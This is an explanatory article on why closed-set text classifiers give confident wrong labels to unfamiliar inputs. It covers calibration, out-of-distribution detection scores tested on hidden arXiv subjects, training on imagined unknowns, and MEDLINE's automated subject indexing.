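# Confident Wrong Labels: How Text Classifiers in Content Moderation and Academic Search Handle Unfamiliar Inputs

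## Why a classifier gives a confident label to something it has never seen

Text classifiers are programs that label text automatically. Social media companies use them in content moderation to find posts that break their rules, such as hate speech, harassment or spam. Libraries and academic search engines use them to tag papers by subject, so that readers can find papers on a subject even when the papers do not contain their search words. Most text classifiers are closed-set, which means they must give every text one or more labels from a list their developers fixed in advance.

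A classifier's list of labels rarely covers every input it receives. Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*, mention search engines that must tag papers from new research areas and content filters that encounter new slang or memes. Researchers have studied the problem for more than a decade, but mostly in image recognition, and many text systems still assume that every input belongs to a known category, according to *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026).

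### From text to label

A closed-set classifier starts with labelled examples, such as a few hundred thousand abstracts that people have marked as physics, economics or biology. The program turns each abstract into a long list of numbers, called features, which reflect its words and, in modern systems, how the words combine. For each label, it also stores a list of weights, one per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. The total is the logit for that label, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. An abstract that often mentions photons and wavelengths should get a high logit for physics.

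The weights start out random, so the logits are useless at first. Training improves them using a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gives to the right label. The penalty is 0.69 when the right label gets 50%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. After each batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. The penalty never quite reaches zero, so pushing the right logit further above the others always reduces it. Because every training abstract belongs to physics, economics or biology, training never rewards doubt about all three.

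A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p(label k) = e^(logit k) / [e^(logit 1) + e^(logit 2) + … + e^(logit K)]

Suppose the words about waves, energy and pressure in a seismology paper are enough to produce logits of 4.0 for physics, 1.0 for economics and 0.5 for biology. Raising e to each logit gives 54.60, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 58.97. Dividing each by the total gives 92.6% for physics, 4.6% for economics and 2.8% for biology. The program files the paper under physics with a confidence score of 93%, exactly as it would an optics paper with the same three logits.

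The 93% is the estimated probability of the top field if the text belongs to one of these three fields, which is a narrower claim than most people would think. Softmax only compares the known labels with one another. Subtracting 5 from every logit in the example gives −1.0, −4.0 and −4.5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, although the evidence for every field is now much weaker. Some methods for detecting unknown inputs use the raw logits for this reason. With three labels, the top score also can't fall below 33%, and even a three-way tie is ambiguous, because it could come from an unfamiliar input or from a paper that mixes physics, economics and biology.

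Developers sometimes add a fourth label, "none of these". Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) call this a background class in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, and they warn that it works only as well as the examples used to train it. If those examples are recipes and football reports, the classifier won't necessarily give the label to a text about seismology. In a simple hate-speech filter, the "not hateful" label plays a similar role. An abusive post that resembles none of the hateful training examples will tend to get that label, possibly with high confidence, and the filter won't alert anyone.

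Systems that give several labels to one text often score each label separately, so a low score on one label doesn't raise the others. This helps because an unfamiliar text can score low on every label. But the system was trained only on familiar texts, so a seismology paper can still score high on physics.

### Calibration holds for the texts that developers measured it on

A confidence score is useful if it matches how often the label is right. A classifier is well calibrated when, of all the labels it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into buckets by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the buckets, giving fuller buckets more weight. Classifiers often have a high calibration error even on familiar material. Current language models tend to be overconfident, so noticeably fewer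 than 90% of the predictions they make with over 90% confidence may be right, according to *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026).

Suppose the developers have calibrated their classifier correctly. Of 1,000 papers that it labels with 93% confidence, 930 have the right label, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. Then a seismology journal joins the collection, and the classifier labels 200 of its papers as physics, also with 93% confidence. All 200 labels are wrong because the classifier has no right label for seismology. Accuracy among papers labeled with 93% confidence falls to 930 out of 1,200, or 77.5%, and the gap grows to 15.5 percentage points. The classifier hasn't changed, but calibration also depends on the population of texts, which has.

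Temperature scaling, the standard fix, does not solve this problem. It divides all logits by a constant before the softmax step. With a constant of 2, the physics score in the example drops from 93% to 72%. But developers choose the constant using familiar texts, then apply it to every text. The classifier becomes less confident about both the optics paper and the seismology paper, and still labels both as physics.

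Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how reliable a model's confidence remains when the data changes. For text, they trained a small network on postings from ten online discussion groups, where it reached 95.5% accuracy, and then gave it postings from ten other groups and sentences from an unrelated corpus. With most methods, the probabilities were more evenly spread for the unseen groups than for the familiar ones, and most evenly spread for the unrelated sentences. But temperature scaling did not noticeably raise uncertainty on the unseen groups, and only ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, raised it consistently. Overconfidence was more pronounced on images, where networks trained on handwritten digits mostly gave high-confidence answers to pictures that were not digits.

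That work is seven years old, and its models are tiny by today's standards. A more recent test found a similar pattern with much smaller changes to the input. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting the text in capitals cut a model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the normal text brought the error back down to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalised text would have brought it to 0.116. The recalibration therefore carried over in part, which is about what one would hope for when only the form of the words changes.

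There is also evidence that newer models cope better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models stayed well calibrated on difficult new pictures, while older ones deteriorated sharply. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work in which larger models and larger training collections tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data. This is progress on a somewhat different problem, because the right answer in the image tests was still on the list of labels. When it is not, accuracy is zero whatever the model does, so a calibrated classifier would have to report a confidence of zero, which softmax cannot do.

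### What the ReLU theorem covers

A much-cited mathematical result seems to show that confidence can even rise as an input gets stranger. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

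The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying every number in an input by a growing factor α eventually moves the input into a region it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From there on, each logit is α times a fixed slope, plus a constant. Unless two slopes are exactly equal, the gap between the highest logit and the rest grows without limit, so the highest softmax probability approaches 100%. In the seismology example, if doubling the input simply doubled the logits to 8, 2 and 1, the confidence in physics would rise from 93% to 99.7%.

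Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because a gap that grows without limit still does when divided by a constant. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because these inputs have high confidence. The effect also doesn't require enormous scaling factors. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise, the median factor at which a network reached 99.9% confidence was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the images it was trained on. The problem is specific to the architecture, though. They also showed that another type of network, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, ends up giving the labels nearly equal probability.

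The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so it does not strictly apply even to images, as noted in the paper. The paper's evidence on real images comes from experiments. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles averaged 95% confidence on its own test pictures and still averaged 80% on photographs of house numbers.

Whether the theorem applies to text depends on how the classifier represents words. An older classifier that works on raw word counts is close to the theorem's setting, because pasting the same abstract ten times into one document multiplies every count by ten. Most modern text classifiers are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The argument fails for them because their vocabulary and maximum input length are finite, so an input can't be scaled up without limit. Transformers also contain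 layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps a network's expected output within limits, however far the input is from the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers, so it doesn't apply directly to a hate-speech filter, but it points in the opposite direction from the ReLU result.

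A classifier whose outputs are limited can still be very confident. Logits of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 are well within the limits and still produce 93%. So the theorem does not show that text classifiers must be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, and the work on layer normalisation does not rule it out. Experiments are needed to measure how confident they are in practice. Inputs that resemble the training data may also be a bigger concern than inputs far from it. The seismology paper gets its 93% because it is close to physics, and Yang and colleagues note that abstracts from a field without a label, such as statistics, can look very much like abstracts from a field that has one, such as mathematics.

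### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways, which call for different remedies. Costache and colleagues sort classes by what developers had when they built the system. *Known known* classes have labelled examples. *Known unknown* classes have examples but no label of their own, and developers group them under "none of these". *Unknown known* classes are ones developers know about but have no examples of. *Unknown unknown* classes are ones nobody had thought of. A closed-set classifier properly handles only known known classes.

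The first kind of unfamiliar input belongs to a **new category**. Researchers call this semantic shift. A moderation system from 2019 with labels for spam, harassment and hate speech had none for false COVID-19 cures, so it would have had to classify them as spam or harmless. In academic search, the equivalent is a new research field, like seismology in the example. The label is certain to be wrong or at best too broad, and only changing the list of labels can fix it.

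The second kind is **new wording for an old category**. "Gammon", a word for ham, became an insult in British politics. A classifier might already have a category for insults, but it would not connect the word with that category if all its training texts came from recipes and restaurant reviews. In a milder case from academic search, a subject classifier trained on computer science papers from the 1990s would have plenty of training examples about neural networks, but few or none that used the phrase "deep learning".

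In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) measured how new words affect hate-speech detection. They copied 341 sentences, replacing an ordinary word in each copy with a recently coined one that kept the meaning unchanged, so the label should have stayed the same. Six of the 20 models they tested changed the label more than 10% of the time. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, changed it in 9.4% of cases, and Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity filter, in only 2.9%. Swapping in a familiar synonym might also change some labels, so novelty may not explain all of these changes. The test is still better evidence about the effect of new words than the same paper's comparison across years, in which GPT-4o's score for spotting hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022 (1 would be perfect). Topics, attitudes and vocabulary all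 changed over that period, and the paper does not separate their effects.

The third kind, **familiar words in a new setting**, may be the hardest to notice. On a gaming forum, "I'll kill you next time" is a friendly remark. A paper on computer viruses uses words like "infection", "host" and "mutation" throughout, and the classifier with three labels would probably call it biology. The training texts contained all these words many times. In the new setting the words no longer indicate the same label, but the classifier's confidence is still based on the connection it learned in training.

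In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a large overlap in words was a good sign that it did. They then tested the model on pairs like "The lawyer near the judge slept" and "The judge slept", which still have a large overlap even though the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The model's confidence was barely better than chance at telling these pairs from ordinary ones.

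A new setting does not always make a classifier less accurate. If only the background changes, so that reviews are about restaurants instead of films, words like "best" and "beautifully" keep their meaning. Arora and colleagues call this background shift. Their model for judging film reviews was right 93.8% of the time on films and 94.4% on reviews of businesses. On the sentence-pair task, by contrast, one change of source lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 67.5%. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines a related term, covariate shift, as a change in the inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. Such a shift can still lower accuracy. Putting a text in capitals does not change its correct label, but it lowered the accuracy of the model in the earlier test by 18 points. The gaming forum is a different case because the same text has a different correct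 label there. If nothing in the post reveals where it appeared, the system cannot determine the correct label from the words alone and needs to know the setting.

### Why such inputs keep arriving

Developers collect unfamiliar material, label it and retrain their classifiers, but more keeps arriving. Some comes from new events. There were no news articles about COVID-19 before the outbreak in December 2019, and soon afterwards the subject dominated the news. Costache and colleagues use this as their main example of a category that no earlier training set could have contained. Slang also changes continually, though more slowly. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes how word lists for blocking abuse go out of date, missing new slurs and flagging harmless posts, and how they may fail communities that the original data did not cover. Other languages are an extreme case of new wording.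 A classifier trained on English can only return the labels it learned, so it will still assign one of them to a post in Tagalog.

In moderation, unfamiliar inputs also come from people trying to fool the classifier, a problem libraries mostly don't have. Someone whose post has been removed can respell a word, add spaces, switch to capitals or invent a code word, and try again until something works. Evasion is worse than ordinary drift because the posts that get through are the ones the classifier gets wrong. Its average accuracy on past posts is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on these.

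Sometimes the labeling rules change while the texts stay the same. When a platform rewrites its hate-speech policy, the labels on some of its old training examples become wrong. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) revises its Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the controlled list of subject terms for its database of biomedical papers, MEDLINE, every year. In the 2026 revision, NLM stopped applying the publication type "Clinical Conference" to new papers, though old ones keep it. NLM also warned that its indexing algorithm would keep assigning some 2025 terms for two to three months while staff retrained it, and that it would update the affected records afterward.

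Label lists can also lag far behind the subjects they cover. NLM's *New MeSH Descriptors for 2025* include "Generative Adversarial Networks", a machine-learning technique that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. For about a decade, papers on it had to go under other headings. Some of this delay is hard to avoid, because changing a label can disrupt existing searches. After each annual update, the MSK Library at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, advises researchers to check their saved searches, since any that use a renamed or removed heading may return nothing.

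## An experiment with hidden arXiv subjects

Nobody can collect papers from a research field that doesn't exist yet, so researchers simulate new fields by leaving some existing labels out of the training data. They then check what the classifier does with the papers that belong under those labels. Yang and colleagues did this with arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before journal review. ArXiv sorts papers into 176 subjects, such as artificial intelligence or general relativity.

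Yang and colleagues used a collection of more than two million papers. They picked 132 subjects at random as known and hid the other 44. A paper can have several subjects, and they counted it as unknown only if none of its subjects was among the 132. They tested the classifiers on a random 10% of the papers and trained them on the remaining papers with known subjects.

The classifiers were two language models, BERT (Google, 2018) and GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019). Each took a paper's abstract as input and computed a logit for every known subject. The researchers added a score so that the classifiers could reject papers. Papers that scored below a threshold counted as unknown, and the rest got the label with the highest logit.

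Yang and colleagues compared four scores that work on an already trained classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) points out that such scores avoid retraining, don't affect accuracy on familiar inputs, and need no examples of unknown inputs. The last advantage is only partial here, because Yang and colleagues used some unknown papers to choose the thresholds.

### Four scores for spotting an unknown paper

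**Maximum softmax probability** is the confidence score from the three-label example. The seismology paper, with logits of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5, scores 93%. An optics paper with logits of 9.0, 6.0 and 5.5 also scores 93% because the gaps between the logits are the same, so no threshold on this score can accept one paper and reject the other.

**MaxLogit** is the highest logit before softmax, so the optics paper scores 9.0 and the seismology paper 4.0. Any threshold between these scores separates the papers. This works if unfamiliar papers contain fewer of the features the classifier has learned to detect, so it fails on an unfamiliar paper full of physics vocabulary.

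**Free energy** combines all the logits into one number. Familiar inputs have low energy, so researchers usually flip the sign to make a high score mean "familiar":

negative energy = T × ln[e^(logit 1 / T) + e^(logit 2 / T) + … + e^(logit K / T)]

T is a temperature, as in temperature scaling. With T = 1, the optics paper scores about 9.08 and the seismology paper about 4.08, so this score also distinguishes them. The extra 0.08 is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability, 0.926. Negative energy equals the top logit plus this term, which grows as the classifier becomes less confident. The term's maximum is about 1.1 with three labels and 4.9 with 132.

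**COSTARR** (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) comes from image recognition. It starts from the observation that logits discard information, because a feature with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the logit. Ignoring such features helps to tell the known labels apart, but an unknown input may be unusual in exactly those features.

Suppose a physics logit depends on three features, which measure talk of waves, energy and rock layers, with weights of 1, 1 and 0. A typical physics paper has feature values of 5, 4 and 0. A second seismology paper, heavier on physics than the first, has 5, 4 and 6. Both papers get a physics logit of 9, because the 6 for rock layers is multiplied by zero. COSTARR then takes four steps:

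1. It lists the features, followed by the same features multiplied by their weights. This gives 5, 4, 0, 5, 4, 0 for the physics paper and 5, 4, 6, 5, 4, 0 for the seismology paper.
2. It compares each list with the average list for training papers that the classifier correctly labelled as physics. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. If the typical physics paper matches the average exactly, the similarities are 1 and 0.83.
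3. It adds 1 and divides by 2, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. The similarities become 1 and 0.92.
4. It multiplies by the top logit, rescaled so that the lowest and highest logits among correctly labelled training papers become 0 and 1. If a logit of 9 becomes 0.8, the final scores are 0.80 and 0.73.

A threshold of 0.75 would now reject the seismology paper, which MaxLogit could not do. For one image label that Rabinowitz and colleagues examined, the average logit was 8.96 for pictures that belonged to the label and 8.14 for unknown pictures. The average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37, respectively.

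### How the researchers measured success

Operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) measures accuracy under conditions that imitate real use. The researchers find the best threshold on a separate batch of known and unknown papers, then apply it to the test set. OOSA is the share of test papers that the system handles correctly, either by accepting a known paper and giving it the right label or by rejecting an unknown one.

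In a hypothetical test set of 800 known and 200 unknown papers, a classifier labels 560 of the known ones correctly. Its OOSA is 0.56 if it accepts every paper and 0.20, the share of unknown papers, if it rejects every paper. A threshold that rejects 120 of the unknown papers, but also 60 of the correctly labelled known ones, gives 500 + 120 correct decisions. That is an OOSA of 0.62, or 0.06 higher than accepting everything.

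The area under the open-set classification rate curve (AUOSCR) measures performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of known papers that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown papers that it wrongly accepts. With a perfect filter, the area equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy on known papers, which is 0.70 in the example. If the filter's scores are pure noise, the area is half that, 0.35. A low AUOSCR can therefore come from a poor filter or a poor classifier.

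### The logits' advantage did not appear

| Score | OOSA, BERT | OOSA, GPT-2 | AUOSCR, BERT | AUOSCR, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| MaxLogit | 0.319 | 0.311 | 0.233 | 0.236 |
| COSTARR | 0.319 | 0.303 | 0.236 | 0.223 |
| Free energy | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.150 |

Softmax probability can be the same whether the highest logit is 9.0 or 4.0, yet it did at least as well as the scores that reflect this difference. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in OOSA among softmax, MaxLogit and COSTARR, while free energy scored much lower.

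The filters may have helped even less than they appear to in the table. Yang and colleagues computed OOSA at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This range suits softmax and COSTARR, whose scores lie within it, but logits can be much larger. MaxLogit's OOSA was the same at every threshold, as it would be if the system accepted every paper. If so, 0.319 is the share of test papers that BERT labelled correctly without any filter. The best softmax threshold then added 0.001, and COSTARR added nothing.

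AUOSCR is a fairer test of MaxLogit because it isn't tied to that range, and softmax was slightly ahead on that measure too. COSTARR's one practical advantage was that an operator who picks a poor threshold would lose less accuracy with it. Its OOSA dropped substantially only at thresholds above 0.5 or 0.6, while softmax's dropped above 0.2.

Free energy's OOSA is puzzling. Negative energy is never lower than the top logit, so if every paper passed the MaxLogit thresholds, every paper should also have passed the same thresholds for energy, and both scores would have an OOSA of 0.319. Yang and colleagues describe MaxLogit as a value taken before the classification layer, although that layer normally produces the logits, so the two scores may be calculated from different numbers. The results for BERT and GPT-2, 0.172 and 0.174, are also suspiciously close. If a system rejected every paper,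 its OOSA would be about equal to the share of unknown papers, whichever model it used. Yang and colleagues don't report that share, but 17% is plausible with a quarter of the subjects hidden.

Free energy can also rank papers wrongly when there are many labels. Suppose one paper has a logit of 6 for one subject and 0 for the other 131. Its softmax probability is 75% and its negative energy is 6.28. A vaguer paper has a logit of 4 for one subject and 2 for all the others. Its softmax probability is only 5%, but its negative energy is 6.93, so it ranks as the more familiar of the two. With three labels instead of 132, the negative energies would be 6.00 and 4.24, which puts the papers in the right order. Yang and colleagues did not check whether their logits follow this pattern.

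Energy had done better on text with fewer labels. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) tested eight scores on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It compared them by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar text gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is chance. After training on seven categories of news headlines, energy reached 0.78 on headlines from ten hidden categories, against 0.74 for softmax. On tweets it reached 0.85, against 0.75. Energy had no such advantage when the topic of reviews changed but the labels stayed the same. The best methods overall used the network's features, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest training texts.

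### Small models, many labels or overlapping subjects

Every score did badly, so Yang and colleagues think BERT and GPT-2 were probably too weak for the task, and they would like to repeat the test with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They add that some hidden subjects closely resemble known ones, and that having 176 classes makes this problem worse.

The paper's own preliminary run is evidence against model size as the main cause. The same small model, BERT, reached an OOSA of 0.752 and an AUOSCR of 0.682 with only 8 categories and 200,000 samples. But the run doesn't show whether the number of labels or their overlap matters more, because eight arXiv subjects probably also overlap less than 132 do.

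Results on images help separate the two. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested image classifiers with 1,000 labels. One classifier, ResNet-50, has about a quarter as many parameters as BERT, yet its AUOSCR was 0.66 to 0.72 with softmax and 0.70 to 0.77 with COSTARR. So a small network can work with many labels, at least on images. Most of those labels name distinct objects or animals, whereas many papers could reasonably go under several arXiv subjects.

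Overlap also made a large difference in the benchmark by Baran and colleagues, which used short lists of labels. The best score reached an AUROC of only 0.80 on the hidden news categories, which came from the same website as the known ones. When the classifier was trained on forum posts about computers and the unknowns were posts about politics, the best score reached 0.99.

A larger model should still help label papers from known subjects correctly. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) found that a version of RoBERTa about three times the size of BERT scored 2.8 percentage points higher than BERT on a measure that combines accuracy with the ability to abstain. On arXiv, accuracy on these papers seems to have been a serious limit. If BERT labelled only 32% of all test papers correctly without a filter, even a perfect filter couldn't have produced an AUOSCR anywhere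 near 0.7.

Two later studies computed detection scores from much larger models, with poor results. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, more than a hundred times as large as BERT, to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. They set the softmax threshold so that the system accepted 95% of ordinary comments as familiar. It also accepted every school maths problem they gave it. With the energy score, it accepted 96% of the maths problems. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, it accepted 93% with softmax and 85% with energy. The model had only two labels, so a long list of labels can't explain these results.

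Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on requests from bank customers, treating 38 types as known and 39 as unknown. Softmax had an AUROC of 0.47 and energy 0.42, both slightly worse than a coin toss. Softmax reached 0.91 when the known requests were about travel and the unknown ones about banking, so the closeness of the categories again mattered a great deal. The banking test was harsher than the arXiv one because the researchers never trained the model itself to recognise the 38 types, so its confidence had little to do with them.

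They then trained a simple linear classifier on the numbers in one of the model's inner layers, using examples of both supported and unsupported requests. Its AUROC on the bank requests was 0.96, so the model's inner layers held much of the information needed to tell the two apart, even though the output scores didn't reflect it. But the paper describes only one set of 39 unknown types for this test, so the training examples probably came from the same types as the test examples. A system wouldn't have such examples for a truly new category.

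Overlap between subjects has the most support of the three explanations, and it probably causes more errors when the list is long. Model size is still untested on the arXiv task itself. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable. Running a current model on the same 132 subjects and reporting its ordinary accuracy next to its OOSA would settle much of the question.

### Whether a classifier can answer the question at all

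Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither better scores nor larger models will fix the basic problem. Training teaches a classifier to separate the known labels from one another, but does not require it to learn what separates them all from everything else. They trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a score based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. Likewise, a classifier trained only to tell physics from economics and biology does not have to learn how seismology differs from physics.

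Another problem with softmax, in their view, is that it measures uncertainty about which known label is right, not about whether any of them is. A paper on the physics of cells may get low confidence because physics and biology both fit, while the seismology paper gets 93%. Li, Lu and colleagues found this problem in photographs, where the usual scores could barely separate images containing several known objects from images of unknown objects, with an AUROC of about 0.6. On arXiv, where papers often have several subjects, a strict softmax threshold could reject interdisciplinary papers before unknown ones.

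Scale reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. The largest image model the researchers tested had learned from internet-scale data. Even a classifier trained on that model's features to separate known from unknown images fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC. Some unknown images had features that looked just like those of known ones, so no score computed from the features can tell them apart. The researchers accept that training on large and varied data generally helps.

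Their evidence from text is weaker. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the model also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting its pairs may well be right. Their other text example, QNLI, is a better test because its labels are different. The model accepted more than 92% of its pairs.

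The SNLI case suggests the best reply, which others had made before the position paper appeared. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes judging a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, whether or not the inputs are unfamiliar. By that standard, the Llama 2 toxicity filter made no error in accepting maths problems, provided it labelled them harmless. Softmax also looks more useful, because low confidence can reveal ordinary mistakes. OOSA does not measure this benefit. If the system rejects a known paper that it would have mislabelled, OOSA counts the rejection as an error, even though it would probably help a librarian.

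This is a good reply when the wording or setting is new but the right label is still on the list. It doesn't answer the objection to the scores when the category itself is new, as in the arXiv task. Every label given to a paper from a new category is wrong, so a monitor can catch these errors only by recognising the unknown papers.

Some reported failures are simply due to mistakes in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that wrongly included a category from the training data among the unknowns. Correcting the mistake raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as a complement to the argument of Li, Lu and colleagues, since better test design can remove this problem but not the one they describe. Yang and colleagues avoided the benchmark's mistake by counting a paper as known if any of its subjects was known.

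Li, Lu and colleagues also explain that to estimate whether a text comes from somewhere else, a system has to compare how probable the text is under some other source with how probable it is under the familiar one. A method in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) comes close to this. It takes the ratio between a text's probability under a general language model and its probability under a copy fine-tuned on familiar texts. The general model stands in for all other sources. This makes good sense for maths problems in a comment filter. It's less clear that it would work for seismology, because fine-tuning on physics abstracts could make seismology abstracts more probable too.

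### Training on imagined unknowns

Developers can also show the classifier some unknowns during training. The "none of these" label does this with real examples, and how well it works depends heavily on which examples the developers choose. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unseen" class. It correctly labeled bottles and cans as unseen but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

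Xu and colleagues used language models to generate examples of unfamiliar inputs that a classifier might receive. Their method, CoNAL, begins by giving GPT-3 the list of known labels and asking it to continue the list. For a collection of tweets sorted by emotion, it added labels such as "curiosity" and "despair". The researchers removed synonyms of the known labels, as well as the label they had hidden, so that GPT-3's suggestions wouldn't reveal it. They then gave a smaller model, GPT-J, one example for each known label and had it write a text for one of the new labels. Repeating this produced 100,000 texts.

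They then trained BERT on the real texts in the usual way, with one extra penalty:

penalty = max(0, confidence on an imagined text − confidence on a real text)

If the classifier gives an imagined geology abstract 93% confidence and a real physics abstract 80%, the penalty is 0.13. If it gives the geology abstract 60%, there is no penalty. Each training step compares 40 real texts with 40 imagined ones, which makes 1,600 pairs.

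Outlier exposure, an older and stricter technique, trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all labels for every imagined text. This hurts accuracy on known categories when the imagined texts belong to those categories, as many did. Xu and colleagues checked samples of the imagined news stories by hand and found that 41% belonged to a new category and about half to a known one. On a small collection of questions, outlier exposure with these texts cut accuracy on known categories from 96.6% to 71.3%. CoNAL reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on each of the four datasets.

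CoNAL raised the average AUROC from 0.71 to 0.79. Training with the same penalty on real examples from the hidden categories gave 0.88, so the imagined texts closed about half the gap. AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.91 on the questions, but only from 0.46 to 0.51, which is about chance, on a dataset about relations between people and organisations. A thousand imagined texts were enough for some improvement on every dataset. However, the prompts covered only three to six known labels, and finding new subjects to add to a list of 132 would be much harder.

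Abbas and colleagues updated the idea with a much stronger text generator, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and added a third label for unfamiliar texts. Their toxicity detector no longer accepted any maths problems as ordinary comments, and the share of ToxiGen statements it accepted fell from 93% to 13%. The method worked less well when the familiar and unfamiliar categories were similar. For a detector of unethical answers, the share of unfamiliar answers it accepted, which included hate speech and discrimination, fell from 93% to 66%. Even a detector trained on real examples accepted 51%. When the unfamiliar answers were about sex, drugs and weapons, the share fell from 90% to 56%, but accuracy on the familiar task dropped from 84% to 69%.

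These results probably overstate what a platform could expect. Accuracy on familiar texts differs between tests, which suggests that Abbas and colleagues trained a separate detector for each kind of unknown. Useful examples are much easier to write when someone already knows that the unknown texts will be maths problems.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a way to train a model to handle unknowns without inventing any texts. A small classifier handles the easy requests and sends uncertain ones to a larger language model, along with its best guesses for the label. The larger model picks one of the guesses or answers "out of scope". To train it to give the "out of scope" answer, the developers take an ordinary request and offer only wrong labels. The model thus learns to reject every label on a list, as it must when a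 request belongs to a new category. But it only receives requests that the small classifier was unsure about. With a cutoff of 90%, the seismology paper would keep its physics label, because its score of 93% is too high for it to be sent to the larger model.

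## MEDLINE: automated subject headings and the searches that depend on them

In the arXiv experiment, researchers hid labels to see what a classifier does without them. NLM faces this problem in practice whenever it adds a heading to MeSH, because its indexing algorithm has no examples of papers with that heading.

MEDLINE had more than 32 million records in 2024, and many people search it through PubMed, a free website. A record contains a paper's title, usually its abstract, and a list of MeSH headings. As Wilson (2025) explains in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, a paper that uses only the term "heart attacks" can still get the heading Myocardial Infarction, so a search for that heading finds it. Headings are especially useful for systematic reviews, which try to collect every study on a question, because a study the search misses can't influence the review's conclusions.

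### From rules to a neural network

Indexers used to read each paper and choose its subject headings, with suggestions from a program starting in 2002. Their backlog peaked at over 850,000 records, and a new paper typically waited one to three months for its headings, according to the National Library of Medicine (NLM). In April 2022, NLM finished handing the work over to an algorithm called Medical Text Indexer-Auto (MTIA), and the wait fell to a day.

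MTIA searched the title and abstract for words from a dictionary of headings, synonyms and other trigger phrases. It ranked the matches by how often and where the words appeared, then refined the result with hundreds of handwritten rules. The word "patients", for instance, triggered the heading Humans, except in veterinary journals. MTIA also took headings from similar records already in MEDLINE, according to Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*.

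In April 2024, NLM replaced MTIA with MTIX, a system of neural networks. NLM trained it on millions of records from 2007 to 2022, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024), using only records that people had indexed without input from MTIA. MTIX does not depend on exact phrases, so it can assign Hip Fractures to a paper about "hip and knee fractures". It can also distinguish the idiom "the elephant in the room" from a mention of the animal. Like MTIA, it does not process the full text of a paper, partly because NLM's agreements with publishers don't allow it.

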